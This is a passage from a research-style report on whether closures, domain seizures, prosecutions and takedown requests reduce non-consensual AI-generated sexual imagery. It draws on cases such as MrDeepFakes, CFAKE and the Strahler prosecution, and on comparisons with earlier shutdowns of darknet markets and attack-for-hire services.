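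Better tools are the most likely source of the remaining growth. Flux, an open-weight image model, came out in August 2024, three months before the data begin. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), a study of the modified versions that users share, found that sexual versions of Flux accounted for about 12% of downloads of such versions on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, or 291,000 a month. Many of these versions don't depict a real person, but 130 Flux models, mostly on another site, Civitai, were sexual and built to imitate someone.

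The number of sellers was also growing, including in places with no connection to MrDeepFakes. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* identified 593 offers of sexual AI services on the freelance marketplace Fiverr, most of them with features that could produce images of real people. Of the sellers, 74.9% had joined in 2025. Some may have been banned sellers who opened new accounts, since most of the offers broke Fiverr's rules, but a much smaller share of sellers in the other categories the researchers checked had joined that year.

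Evidence from Civitai is less direct. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) found that the share of requests that were sexual rose over time on Civitai's paid request board. But of the 321 requests there for images of real people, only 24 were openly sexual.

About 72% of all posts ever made in Website A's section for fakes date from the study period, so the section was either new or already growing very quickly. A mixture of long-established sections such as "Celebrities" or "Cam Girls" can reproduce the site's general ups and downs, but it can't predict how many people will start making synthetic images when the tools improve. The gap of 737 posts therefore combines the effects of the closure, the law and the new tools, which the study cannot separate. The closure may even have reduced the total, with growth from new tools hiding the reduction.

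A better estimate would need a control section where synthetic images were growing for the same reasons but which the closure could not affect. One candidate is a forum in a language few MrDeepFakes users spoke, in a country without a similar law. This control would be imperfect, since MrDeepFakes had Russian and French sections, but it would at least reflect the same improvements in tools.

### What the closure meant for the people depicted

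When MrDeepFakes closed, a woman whose only video was on the site was no longer exposed, unless someone had saved the video and posted it elsewhere. More than 40% of the people depicted on the site appeared there only once. The closure also ended a service that could connect a buyer with a producer in less than a day. Counting posts on other sites does not measure either effect.

Such a count also can't show what the new posts contain. The 737 extra posts a week on Website A would be recurrence if they were old MrDeepFakes videos that people had saved or new images of the same women, but not if they showed women whom nobody had depicted before.

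Most threads on Website A concern one named person, which makes it unusually easy to check whether posts there about MrDeepFakes victims increased after the closure. A researcher could count new posts, before and after the closure, about each of the 3,803 people identified on MrDeepFakes, and compare them with posts about people who had threads on Website A but no videos on MrDeepFakes. If posts about the MrDeepFakes victims rose faster after May 2025, the closure would have exposed them again elsewhere.

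The same method would not work for 4chan, where posters are anonymous and most requests seem to concern private individuals. MrDeepFakes had a rule against targeting such people, though its moderators often ignored it. Any former users who moved to 4chan's request board would have found nothing there to discourage them from asking for pictures of a classmate or a colleague like Elena.

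## What do arrests and domain seizures achieve?

MrDeepFakes closed because a private company stopped serving it. Since then, prosecutors and regulators have begun seizing sites' web addresses and taking producers to court. Most of these cases date from 2026, so there is good information about what the authorities removed but very little about what happened next.

### Two seizures in 2026

In June 2026, American agents seized CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com in the first domain seizure under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The sites published fake sexual images of famous women, including heads of state, athletes and television presenters, which visitors could browse by tags such as "forced" and "degradation". According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*, Italian police had alerted the Americans. The Americans then shared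 their evidence with France under the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cooperation against cybercrime, and French police arrested a man in Nice on 10 June.

The Paris prosecutor's office (2026) suspects the man, a 47-year-old computer specialist previously unknown to the courts, of running the site. It started in 2007, had 200,000 user accounts and received nearly 4 million views a month. Police also seized 34.7 ether (a cryptocurrency) worth €48,521, which prosecutors describe as advertising income.

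On 14 September, Manhattan District Attorney Alvin Bragg announced the seizure of 12 more domains. The operation began when one woman reported that a site was showing images of her (Lane, 2026, *Manhattan DA seizes 12 deepfake porn sites*).

| | CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com | The 12 Manhattan domains |
|---|---|---|
| People depicted | About 14,000 | About 1,200 |
| Source of income | Advertising | Selling videos |
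| What authorities took | Domains and a server | Domains |
| Arrests | One | None when announced |
| Longest possible sentence | Two years under the US Act; seven under a French law on running illegal platforms | One year under New York law |

*Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites* (2026) calls the operation the largest known seizure of AI-generated celebrity deepfake websites. It may be the largest by number of sites, but CFAKE depicted more than ten times as many people as the 12 sites did. Some of CFAKE's pictures may be hand-edited fakes, since the site opened a decade before face-swapping software appeared.

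### What a domain seizure changes

When someone types a domain name, the browser looks it up in a directory to find the right machine and connects to it. In a seizure, a court orders the company that keeps the directory to change the entry, so the name leads to a machine that the authorities control and visitors see a notice of the seizure. An American company keeps the directory for all names ending in .com, so an American court can order the change even if the site's operator lives in France.

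Seizing a domain does not affect the machine that stores the videos. The owner can connect that machine to a new domain and reopen within hours, and users who learn the new name lose nothing. Manhattan District Attorney Alvin Bragg expects this, and his office will monitor the sites and try to take down any that return on new domains, according to Greig (2026), in *Manhattan DA takes down 12 AI deepfake porn sites*.

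In the CFAKE case, US authorities also seized a server and sent it to the Paris office, which should make the site harder to rebuild. But they sent it on 5 May, about five weeks before they seized the domains. If the site stayed online in between, it was running from another copy of the files, and someone may still have that copy.

Neither kind of seizure affects the software, users' saved copies or the people who make the images. The producers who sold videos through the Manhattan sites lost a place to sell them, but they still have the videos and can make more. Search engines may also keep listing pages from a seized site.

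### The end of an archive

For the people depicted, the main benefit is that a large, searchable collection is no longer available. CFAKE held more than 300,000 images and 7,000 videos of 14,000 people, an average of about 22 files each. If all of them stayed online for a year, the average victim's exposure on that site would be

22 files × 365 days ≈ 8,000 exposure days

The typical victim probably had fewer files than the average, because a few celebrities tend to account for much of any such archive. But to get her images taken down through removal requests, she would still have had to find every file and report it to the operator of a site devoted to such images. The seizure took all the files offline at once, including images of women who didn't know the images existed.

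The flow of new images is easier to replace. CFAKE gained about 350 files a week, less than half of Website A's unexpected weekly gain in 2025, so a single forum could probably host everything CFAKE's uploaders produced. The seizure therefore probably reduced exposure to old images more than it prevented new ones.

### A producer who carried on after his arrest

James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, was the first person convicted under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Between December 2024 and June 2025 he sent at least six women harassing messages with real and synthetic nude images of them, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*. He also sent synthetic pornographic videos of one woman to her co-workers.

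One victim went to the police in January 2025. Beck writes in *Fake Images and Real Victims* that she had already confided in Strahler, a friend who told her how much it hurt him to see this happen. Police soon questioned him, and he admitted sending the messages. They charged him, a court ordered him not to contact her, and he went free. A detective on the case explains in A&E Crime + Investigation's *An Ohio Man Was the First to Be Convicted* that the charge was only a misdemeanour because Ohio had no law against sexual extortion at the time.

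Three months later, one of the woman's co-workers began receiving the images. Strahler had already admitted sending at least one of them in January. He was a known producer under a court order, but he had kept the file and was re-posting it. Police seized his phone in April and found that he was targeting two other women. He faced more misdemeanour charges and posted a $50,000 bond, and in June further women came forward (Cole, 2026, *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*). The harassment stopped that month, when police arrested him again and federal prosecutors took over.

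The first arrest seems to have left Strahler with everything he needed to continue. Investigators eventually found more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based models on his phone. If police had seized the phone in January, they might have discovered the other women three months earlier and taken away the image that he sent again in April.

In September 2026 a federal judge sentenced Strahler to 15 years in prison. The new Act can account for only a small part of that, because it allows at most two years for publishing a forgery of an adult and three for one of a minor. He had also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse. A man like Mark, who makes a picture of one adult and posts it without threats, would face a much shorter sentence.

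Imprisoning Strahler didn't remove the images he had posted of his victims, either. He had uploaded them to a pornographic site that stayed online until Dutch authorities took it down in May 2026, 11 months after his last arrest. Unless someone deleted the images sooner, they were available until then.

### The Brooklyn arrests

By July 2026, Beck had counted two other defendants under the Act, whose arrests federal prosecutors in Brooklyn announced on 20 May. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*, a 51-year-old from New Jersey allegedly published at least 360 albums depicting about 90 women, and a 20-year-old from Texas allegedly published about 113 albums depicting about 50 women, some of them not public figures. One of the younger man's albums reportedly started from a woman's yearbook pictures. Prosecutors have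 yet to prove either case, and there appears to be no public report of a plea or trial.

The counts begin on 19 May 2025, the day the president signed the Act. If the allegations are true, the older man posted almost an album a day throughout the first year that doing so was a federal crime. The FBI identified him by comparing his profile picture with driving-licence records, which suggests he didn't expect anyone to look for him.

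### Civil orders and lawsuits

A civil court can order a person to take images down, but it depends on that person to obey. Antonio Rotondo posted synthetic images of well-known Australian women on MrDeepFakes. After a court ordered him to remove images and stop sharing them, he emailed them to 50 addresses, including that of Australia's online safety regulator, according to AAP's *Deepfake porn creator cops huge fine*. He had been living in the Philippines, and the regulator began Federal Court proceedings days after police found that he had travelled to Australia. The images came down once he gave officials his passwords.

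The penalties came slowly. Rotondo's contempt fines totalled A$25,000, including A$10,000 that Justice Derrington of the Federal Court imposed on one charge. The court later added a civil penalty of A$343,500, which the eSafety Commissioner's *Court orders $343,500 penalty for posting deepfakes of Australian women* describes as a strong message to anyone who commits this abuse. In a separate criminal case, a jury convicted him of 17 offences, including stalking and distributing intimate images, and in September 2026 he was sentenced to two years in prison. Information Age's *Deepfake creator jailed over sexualised images* (2026) reports that he had already served the two years while awaiting trial but remained in custody on other charges.

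The first person sentenced under Australia's federal law on synthetic sexual images was not jailed. He had made and distributed explicit images of a teenage girl, and the judge found that he had no malicious motive, according to IBTimes UK's *Australian Man Who Made Deepfake Porn of Teenage Girl Avoids Jail* (2026).

Companies have also sued. Greig notes that Microsoft brought a case in 2025 against six developers who had used its AI services to create sexual images of celebrities, and Beck reports that X sued a Grok user in July 2026 after his arrest over the exploitation of minors. On 16 July 2026, San Francisco's city attorney demanded that Apple and Google remove 13 nudifiers from their app stores. His letters put legal pressure on two large companies, which are much easier to find than the people behind the apps.

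### Did the sites, users or offenders return?

Beck found in July that both CFAKE addresses still displayed the seizure notice, about a month after the authorities took them. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the site stayed closed, since an operator who reopened it would use a new address. The suspect's trial was due to start on 7 July, and there appears to be no public report of a verdict. When he announced the Manhattan seizure, Bragg promised to watch for revived sites, but a promise made that day can't show whether any came back.

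There is also no good measure of where the users went. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's data end before either seizure. Repeating their comparison for CFAKE would be difficult because two other events came shortly before its seizure. The 48-hour removal rule for platforms took effect on 19 May 2026, and the Brooklyn arrests followed a day later, about three weeks before the seizure. The Manhattan seizures would make a somewhat cleaner test, although Strahler's sentence had been in the news the week before.

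The evidence on reoffending consists of individual cases. Strahler and Rotondo both kept offending after the first legal action against them, while they were free. Neither has had a chance to reoffend since his sentence, because Strahler is in prison and Rotondo was still in custody in September. The Australian man who avoided jail was sentenced only in October.

These cases probably make producers look more persistent than they are. Beck observes that federal prosecutors have used the Act against the most prolific uploaders and people who ignored earlier warnings. A producer who stops after one police visit is unlikely to appear in a press release. To estimate how often producers reoffend, researchers would need a list of everyone police warned or charged, and would have to check for new images of each person's victims over the following years.

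### Who has reason to be afraid

Two academics interviewed by A&E Crime + Investigation, Elizabeth Jaffe and Adam Scott Wandt, expect the publicity around Strahler to discourage others. They may be right about people who don't know that publishing these images is a crime. But the risk of federal prosecution is low. Federal prosecutors had charged three people in the Act's first 14 months, whereas 1,880 accounts had uploaded videos to MrDeepFakes alone by late 2023. Wandt says the behaviour is too common for federal prosecutors to take every case, and he thinks state laws are the main need. Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) cites other experts who warn that such cases are becoming harder to prosecute.

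Commercial operators are better targets. There are fewer of them, and each needs a lasting address, a server and a way to collect money, any of which can lead investigators to a person. They also face heavier penalties. In France, running a platform that allows illegal transactions carries up to seven years in prison and a €500,000 fine, compared with three years and €75,000 for publishing a synthetic sexual image online. The €48,521 that police found in Nice is less than a tenth of the larger fine, although the suspect may have earned and spent more. Bragg told reporters that he wants to pursue "the infrastructure of crime" and considers the people who host the content a good place to start.

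Enforcement also helps victims in ways that image counts don't measure. Greig reports that some victims told Bragg's office they hadn't known anything could be done about the sites, and a single complaint led to action on behalf of about 1,200 people. In Ohio, police searched one phone and found victims they hadn't known about. At Rotondo's sentencing, women told the court what he had done to them, and one said that women should not have to avoid photographs or withdraw from public life to protect themselves.

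## Why are removed producers replaced, and when does removal work?

An arrest removes one producer, but the total supply of synthetic images falls only if neither the remaining producers nor newcomers make up the difference. Whether they do depends on how easy it is to start producing them. The best evidence on that comes from the 4chan community that Medeiros and colleagues followed for 165 days in 2025.

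### How newcomers get started

A newcomer needs little skill because other people have already written guides and made ready-to-use files. The community talked in one thread at a time, and whenever a thread filled up, someone opened another and posted links to the same guides. The researchers followed those links and found 156 add-on files, each of which adapts an image model to depict a particular person. The files covered 141 celebrities, all women.

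Each extra image costs almost nothing, because the software is free and someone who already owns a suitable computer pays only for electricity. A producer can therefore carry on without customers, so cutting off his income may not stop him.

The files can also stay in circulation after their producers are removed. One admired member shared his only by torrent, which lets users copy files directly from each other's computers. Another user thought he did this because he was American. Arresting him would stop him from making new files, but the police would have no central copy to delete.

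The community also trains new producers who can replace those removed. Posts that taught people or shared tools made up only 1.3% of the total, but posts sharing tools drew replies more often than any other kind. Nearly all the named users who began making images during the study had first joined the general conversation, and many had been in contact with an educator before they began. When one user asked how to make images of people he knew, another told him to follow the guide with photos of the girl he wanted, saying he had done this himself for every girl he knew.

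Demand survives the loss of any one producer because producers never met most of it. On 4chan, users asked for images 17,702 times, and only 62 of those requests (0.4%) received an image in reply. The true share is probably higher, since a producer might post an image without replying to the request, and the software that sorted the posts missed some. Even so, requests fared much better on MrDeepFakes, where nearly all paid requests received a reply. On 4chan, where producers mostly work for free, a person who wants a particular image usually has to make it himself or pay a nudifier. About three quarters of the requests for tools and other resources were for things people need to make their own images.

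People may also adapt when they lose a source of tools. The model-sharing site Civitai removed models of real people in May 2025. The 4chan community mentioned tools most often in July and August, and one user wrote that members now had to make private versions. Medeiros and colleagues call this possible displacement, but their data begin on 9 June, so they can't compare the summer peak with activity before the ban.

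### A simple model of replacement

A small model helps to separate the effect of removing producers from the effect of new ones arriving. Let N be the number of active producers, a the number who start each month, and x the share who stop each month for any reason. The number of producers stays level when as many people start as stop:

a = x × N*, so N* = a/x

The numbers that follow are invented to show how the model behaves. If ten people start each month and 10% of producers stop, the number settles at 10/0.1 = 100. Now suppose that police remove 50 of them in one day. In the following month ten people start as usual, but only five stop, so the total rises to 55. The gap shrinks by a tenth each month:

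gap after t months = 50 × 0.9ᵗ

The table compares this single large operation with steady pressure that permanently doubles the exit rate to 20% a month.

| Months later | Producers after one removal of 50 | Producers after exit rate doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 55 | 90 |
| 3 | 64 | 76 |
| 7 | 76 | 60 |
| 12 | 86 | 53 |
| 24 | 96 | 50 |

After about seven months, newcomers have closed half of the gap left by the single operation, and after two years hardly any of it remains. Removing 50 people still prevents about 500 months of production in total, because at an exit rate of 10% a month the average producer would have stayed for another ten months. Doubling the exit rate has a small effect at first but eventually halves the number of producers. To maintain that reduction, police would have to remove about five people every month indefinitely.

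Halving the number of newcomers to five a month would also bring the total down to 50. A measure that makes it harder to start producing these images could therefore lower the total as much as a permanent campaign of arrests, without the need to identify any producers.

An exit rate of about 10% a month is realistic for an illegal online trade. In *Measuring the Longitudinal Evolution of the Online Anonymous Marketplace Ecosystem*, Soska and Christin (2015) tracked sellers on darknet markets, which are hidden websites that mostly sell drugs. Half of the sellers had left within 220 days, or roughly 9% a month. But about a quarter kept selling for years, whereas a constant exit rate would leave only about a tenth after two years. If makers of synthetic images behave similarly, arresting a long-term producer prevents much more than the ten months of production that a constant 10% rate implies,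 while many of the others would soon have stopped anyway.

The model also assumes that the number of newcomers doesn't depend on how many producers there are, which is wrong if producers train their successors. Suppose that each month five people start on their own and each existing producer brings in another 0.05. The total still settles at 100, but after police remove 50, the community recovers more slowly because fewer people are left to teach, and closing half the gap takes more than 13 months. Doubling the exit rate would bring the total down to 33 instead of 50. This is a reason to target the producers who teach others, although that reasoning fails if people keep learning from their guides after they have left.

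Removing a producer could also bring new sellers into the market sooner, because the producer's paying customers start looking for someone else.

### When the remaining producers can do the work

Even a large fall in the number of producers may not reduce the number of images. Suppose that each of the 100 producers could make 50 images a month, and customers ask for 2,000. Together they could make 5,000, so they are busy less than half the time. If police remove 50, the rest can still make 2,500 and every customer still gets an image. Output falls only when fewer than 40 producers remain:

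images made = the smaller of images requested and N × images each producer can make

This fits a paid market like the one on MrDeepFakes, where sellers competed for customers. It doesn't fit the 4chan thread, where producers ignored nearly all requests and posted what they liked, so each one who left would take his own output with him. A few mattered far more than the rest. Ten users wrote about two thirds of the named posts, though few posts carried a name.

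Nudifiers have the most spare capacity. An operator can rent more computers when more customers arrive, so one surviving service could absorb the customers of several closed ones within days. Police removals hardly affect someone who only wants an ordinary photo undressed, as long as he can find a nudifier that still works.

### Closing services while the customers remain

The closest parallel to nudifiers is the attack-for-hire trade, in which websites charge unskilled customers a few dollars a month to flood someone else's website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studies the largest police operation against these services. In December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 of the biggest services, about half of those then operating. Police seized 13 more in May 2023.

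The researchers had unusually good data. They hosted the page shown on the seized domains, so they could count its visitors. They also had four separate records of attacks, including two from networks of decoy machines. They used past trends and the time of year to estimate how many attacks to expect in each record, then compared this with the actual number.

Of the 48 services that lost their domains in December, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. They mostly used nearly identical names but received 80–90% fewer visits than before. Attacks worldwide fell by 20–40%, then recovered within about six weeks. Attacks often dip at Christmas anyway, so the seizures may account for only part of the fall. The May seizures had no clear effect. Nine of the 11 services involved had already lost a domain in December, and all 11 returned, typically within two days.

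Six weeks is much shorter than the seven months in the model. Vu and colleagues found that new, smaller services drove most of the recovery, while the two largest, which claimed over half of all attacks, survived both rounds and stayed about the same size. Some operators who quit may have helped their successors. One advertised his site's source code for sale three months after the seizures, so a buyer could have opened a similar service without writing the code.

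Preparation also made the seizures less effective. Some operators keep spare domains so they can return after a seizure, a tactic police had seen in an earlier operation, when they seized 15 attack-for-hire domains in December 2018. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) describes one of those services, whose operator had registered a spare domain that June. Three days after the seizure, the spare domain was among the million most visited websites in the world, and customers could still log in with their old passwords.

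Similar shutdowns of sex-advertising sites in 2018 allow a more direct estimate of displacement. In March, Congress passed laws that made websites liable for knowingly assisting sex trafficking. Craigslist closed its personal advertisements two days later, and in April the Department of Justice seized Backpage, the largest site for sex advertisements. *Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns* (Zeng, Smith and Danaher, 2022) compared 153 American cities. The closures removed more advertisements per resident in cities where people had relied heavily on the two sites, so any effect should have been larger there.

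Seven months after the closures, the displacement ratio was 0.73, meaning that other sites had gained 73 advertisements for every 100 that Backpage and Craigslist had lost. The average ratio over the whole period after the closures was 0.41, so the market shrank at first and then moved steadily back towards its old size. More than three quarters of the increase went to sites outside American jurisdiction. Searches for alternatives to Backpage rose sharply in April, and users found the surviving sites easily because nearly all of them appeared in the first 20 Google results.

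Zeng and colleagues found no effect of the closures on recorded trafficking cases, prostitution arrests, rapes or murders of women. The trafficking figures are incomplete, and arrests partly reflect police effort, so the study could have missed modest effects. But the closures removed the market's two dominant companies almost at once, and most of the trade still resumed within months.

Darknet markets recovered from closures too. Soska and Christin repeatedly estimated sales on 16 markets between 2013 and 2015, using the reviews that buyers left. Silk Road's sales were about $300,000 a day in early 2013. Police closed it in October and arrested its operator, but by late January 2014 its successors' combined sales were far higher than Silk Road's had been. In November 2014 an international police operation closed Silk Road 2.0 and several smaller markets. Sales on the remaining markets were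 back above half the previous total within weeks, but the reliable data stop soon afterwards, so it isn't clear whether sales recovered fully.

### Making the next service harder to trust

In 2017, police tried to prevent this kind of recovery. After the FBI closed the market AlphaBay without announcing that it was responsible, many users moved to a rival called Hansa, which Dutch police were secretly running. The Dutch police collected data on Hansa's users for 27 days before closing it and revealing the operation.

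In *Lost in the Dream*, Van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018) looked for sellers from AlphaBay and Hansa on Dream Market, which then became the leading site. By matching names or encryption keys, they linked 131 of the 220 sellers who registered there in July and August 2017 to AlphaBay, Hansa or both. Only 2% of the 220 came from Hansa alone. About a third of the 131 had changed their name, key or both, which puts them at a disadvantage because buyers choose sellers by reputation.

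Van Wegberg and Verburgh interpret the near absence of Hansa sellers as a sign that the covert operation had frightened them. But Hansa was a small market, so few of its sellers would have turned up on Dream Market anyway. Another 40% of the new sellers had no visible history, and some may have been Hansa sellers starting again under new names. The operation made sellers who moved harder to recognise, which is different from making them stop, though losing a reputation does hurt a seller.

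The same tactic would be difficult to use here because a police force that secretly ran a nudifier or a forum for synthetic images would have to process or display pictures of real victims to keep up the pretence. British police avoided the equivalent problem in the attack-for-hire case by building fake services that launched no attacks and warned visitors who registered. The fake sites drew about 7,000 visits in two months, and interest faded after about a week.

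Zeng and colleagues also review studies in which broader enforcement worked better. Closing or blocking one or two large piracy sites mostly moved users to others, but when authorities disrupted many sites, some users went back to buying films legally. In a study of darknet drug sales, police action against several sellers cut trade without a matching rise elsewhere, while the markets stayed open. Arrests can reduce online trade, at least when sellers depend on reputations that take time to build.

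### When a community loses its meeting place

Kiwi Farms is a forum whose members organise harassment of individuals, many of them transgender or disabled. In 2022 a Canadian activist they had targeted campaigned for technology companies to stop serving it. Cloudflare, which shields websites from attacks, dropped the forum on 3 September, and other companies followed. The forum went offline for a week in September and again in October.

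*No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) compares the forum's activity in the months before and after Cloudflare's decision, using a copy of every public post since 2013, more than 10 million in total. Once the forum stabilised, posts, active users and visits were down by about half. During the outages many members moved to the forum's Telegram channels, but they returned when the site did. Activity on the main rival forum did not change significantly, so most of those who left do not seem to have moved there.

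The losses were uneven. Before the disruption, the most active 9% of members wrote 80% of the posts. About half of this core group stayed, compared with only 13% of everyone else. If those who left had been typical of their groups, posts would have fallen by

(0.51 × 80%) + (0.87 × 20%) ≈ 58%

which is close to the actual fall. The forum also gained about 1,500 newcomers, possibly because of the publicity, and for a few weeks their posts were more hostile than those of established members. The study has no comparison group, so other causes may have contributed to the fall.

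The forum survived because its owner was determined and technically able. He found new suppliers, wrote his own protection against attacks and eventually hosted the site through his own company, while the campaigners had largely lost interest within weeks. Losing a supplier only interrupts a forum that has backups and a determined owner, whereas MrDeepFakes, by its own account, had lost its data as well as its supplier.

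Reddit's 2015 bans are the clearest success among these cases. The company closed r/fatpeoplehate and r/CoonTown for harassment. Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues analysed more than 100 million posts and comments in *You can't stay here* to examine what the members did next. More of them left Reddit than expected, according to Vice's *study finds that banning trolls works to some degree*, and those who stayed used much less hate speech. The study covered only Reddit, so it can't show what the people who left did elsewhere.

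After later bans, some people did carry on elsewhere. In their review of earlier research, Vu, Hutchings and Anderson note that after Reddit banned r/incels in 2017, two independent forums for its members grew rapidly. When Reddit users moved from r/The_Donald to their own website, they posted less but in more extreme terms. Similarly, after the ban on r/deepfakes, its replacement, MrDeepFakes, was much less active but became a market for paid videos.

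### Why some effects lasted

Removal worked best when people had nowhere equally good to go. A banned Reddit group could set up its own site, but it lost the casual readers who came across its posts while browsing. Kiwi Farms also lost far more of its occasional members than its core members. Sex advertisers, by contrast, needed only one search to find a site that served the same purpose. Attack services were harder to find after the seizures because search results filled up with news and legal information. But about a quarter of visitors to the seized sites tried more than one of them, so many customers already knew of alternatives.

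An operator with rare skills can keep a site running against heavy opposition, as the owner of Kiwi Farms did, so a campaign that leaves him in place will probably have to be repeated. If he stops, he may be hard to replace. But when the skill comes with the software, as with a purchased attack-for-hire site, any buyer can take over.

The evidence for repeated pressure is less consistent. The second round of attack-for-hire seizures achieved less than the first, probably because the weaker operators had already left and those who remained were better prepared. An advertising campaign suggests that constant pressure can do more. Vu and colleagues describe how British police paid for Google advertisements from December 2017 to June 2018 to warn people searching for attack services that such services were illegal. Attacks on UK targets stopped growing for six months while attacks on other countries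 rose, but the effect disappeared soon after the advertisements ended. The model produces the same pattern when the exit or entry rate changes temporarily.

### Do those conditions hold for synthetic images?

Many substitutes are available. Medeiros and colleagues found 54 nudifiers on Reddit in posts from the second half of 2025, and 27% of the people who advertised them promoted more than one. When a user there complained that his usual service had vanished, someone replied with a link to another. New operators can also start from open-weight models, which no one can withdraw.

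Using a nudifier takes no skill, but making add-on files and helping beginners takes some. Few people do this work, and it needs upkeep, since many of the guides that Medeiros and colleagues examined had disappeared by the time they submitted their study. If nobody replaced the guides, fewer newcomers would succeed. But about 90% of the teaching posts were anonymous, so the posters would be hard to find even where a law applied to them. Some long-standing members have also moved to an encrypted messaging app, partly because they believe the law doesn't reach private groups.

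Pressure on producers has been light. In the hypothetical community of 100 producers, halving the number took about five removals every month. Federal prosecutors fell well short of that rate in the first 14 months of the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and there are far more than 100 producers.

The main argument for optimism is that a few commercial services may carry much of the traffic. If so, closing them would cut output sharply, even if thousands of individual producers remained. Reddit provides some support for this. One nudifier was the most mentioned there until October 2025. Its operator then changed the terms of service so that it could cancel rewards and remove credits from users' accounts. Mentions dropped, and most of those that remained were complaints about lost credits. Two thirds of the people who mentioned any nudifier had also posted a referral link, which typically earned them credits.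 Much of the publicity therefore depended on a reward that the operator could withdraw.

Mentions on six subreddits are a poor measure of how many people use each service, and some of this nudifier's users moved to its competitors. The other crackdowns also give reason for caution, because those markets were concentrated too. Backpage and Craigslist dominated sex advertising, Silk Road had few rivals, and two attack-for-hire services claimed over half of all attacks. The first closures had large effects because of this concentration, but most of the activity still came back within weeks or months.

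Closing a large nudifier would have a lasting effect if its size depended on something a successor couldn't easily copy. The software is easy to copy, but a well-known name might not be, since attack-for-hire sites that returned under nearly identical names still lost most of their visitors. An app-store listing, advertising account or card payment service is also hard to replace if the companies that supply it refuse successors too. If they accept successors, the market can refill as the model predicts.

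All of this concerns total output, and the model treats producers as interchangeable. That is roughly true for a famous actress, because many strangers want images of her and any of them can make one. It is much less true for Elena, whose risk comes mainly from Mark. If he stops, she might never be depicted again, even if the total number of producers returns to its old level within months.

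## Does taking images down on request keep them down?

While Mark is free and has his files, Elena's quickest remedy is to ask whoever hosts the picture to delete it. This procedure, called notice and takedown, needs no arrest or court order, and it works even if she doesn't know who made the image. Since 19 May 2026, US law has required most services that carry users' posts to comply within 48 hours.

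### From finding the image to its removal

A victim first has to learn that the picture exists. *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes victims finding out through a casual search, from a friend or a stranger, or, if the abuse is continuing, from a paid service that scans for their images. She then has to work out how the site takes complaints. It may have a form, an email address for its owner, or no contact details. If there is a form, she chooses a category of abuse, gives the link and declares that she is the person shown. A moderator or a program checks the report against the company's rules and either deletes the post or leaves it up. Afterwards she has to keep searching, because the site won't tell her if the picture appears somewhere else.

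For *Mapping the Burden*, Harlan, Jo and Crockett (2026) went through the reporting screens of Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, Reddit, X and Google Search between February and May 2026. Reddit had a category for intimate images at the top of its menu, while Facebook and Instagram placed them under bullying or adult content. Snapchat asked people to report the same image twice, in the app and on a web form. No platform gave a clear date for a decision or a way to ask questions.

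While a report is pending, TikTok and X hide the post from the person who reported it but leave it visible to everyone else. A victim who checks from her own account could think the image is gone even though her colleagues can still see it.

Searching for the images carries risks too. Harlan and colleagues warn that repeated searches can push an image higher in search results and recommendations, and that an abusive partner who has put spyware on the victim's phone may see her searches. They also cite a 2022 study by Refuge, a British domestic abuse charity, which found that more than half of the people who had reported intimate images to a platform received no reply, and that 41% had reported the material more than three times to try to get one.

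### The copyright test on X

When Refuge did its study, American platforms largely decided for themselves how to treat these reports. Li and colleagues tested how X handled them in 2024, when its rules already banned sexual images posted without consent, including synthetic ones. They generated nude images of five fictional women and used facial-recognition and reverse-image searches to check that none resembled a real person. They then posted all five images from each of ten new accounts, for a total of 50 posts, and reported them to X while posing as the women shown.

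They reported 25 of the posts through X's form for non-consensual nudity and the other 25 as copyright infringement under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. This US law requires platforms to remove infringing material promptly after a valid notice.

| | Copyright claim | Non-consensual nudity report |
|---|---|---|
| Posts reported | 25 | 25 |
| Removed within 21 days | 25 | 0 |
| Time to removal | 13 to 25 hours, 20.3 on average | None removed |
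| Action against the posting accounts | All five temporarily suspended | None |
| Extra details X asked for | Street address, link to the original, legal declaration | Official identity document |

The gap is too wide to be due to chance. The posts' obscurity and pornographic hashtags probably don't explain it either, because the posts reported for copyright were just as obscure and carried the same hashtags. X's moderators may still have given the posts low priority, since they averaged only eight views and the site allows consensual adult material.

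Li's explanation, quoted in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online* (Hindi, 2026), is that X responds to legal pressure and not to its own policies. Copyright reports are also easier for a moderator to check than reports of non-consensual nudity. A copyright claim comes with a link to the original, which the moderator can compare with the post, but nothing in a nude picture shows whether the woman agreed to it. A law on intimate images can add legal pressure without making consent easier to check.

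Copyright is a poor substitute for such a law. The copyright in Elena's wedding photo belongs to whoever took it, so she may have no claim. X also passes the claimant's name and address to the person who posted the image, so if Mark had posted it there and Elena had filed a claim, X would have sent him her home address.

While preparing the experiment, the researchers also posted duplicate images and made a copyright claim against only one copy of each. X removed that copy and left the other up, even when the same account had posted both.

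### What the TAKE IT DOWN Act requires

The Act gives intimate-image reports the legal backing that copyright claims already had. *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance*, a briefing from the law firm Wiley, lists three duties. A platform must set up a way for victims or their representatives to request removal, explain it clearly and conspicuously, and remove the image within 48 hours of a request. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces these duties, a platform must also remove any identical copies it knows about. Platforms had to comply by 19 May 2026 (FTC, 2026). The FTC reminded businesses that day that each violation can cost a platform up to $53,088.

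The rule on identical copies addresses the problem Li and colleagues found with duplicates, but only within one platform. If Mark crops the picture or someone posts it on another site, Elena has to make another request. The duty covers only services that mainly carry users' posts and sites that regularly publish non-consensual intimate images, and Harlan and colleagues note an exemption for services that mostly offer material the provider has chosen.

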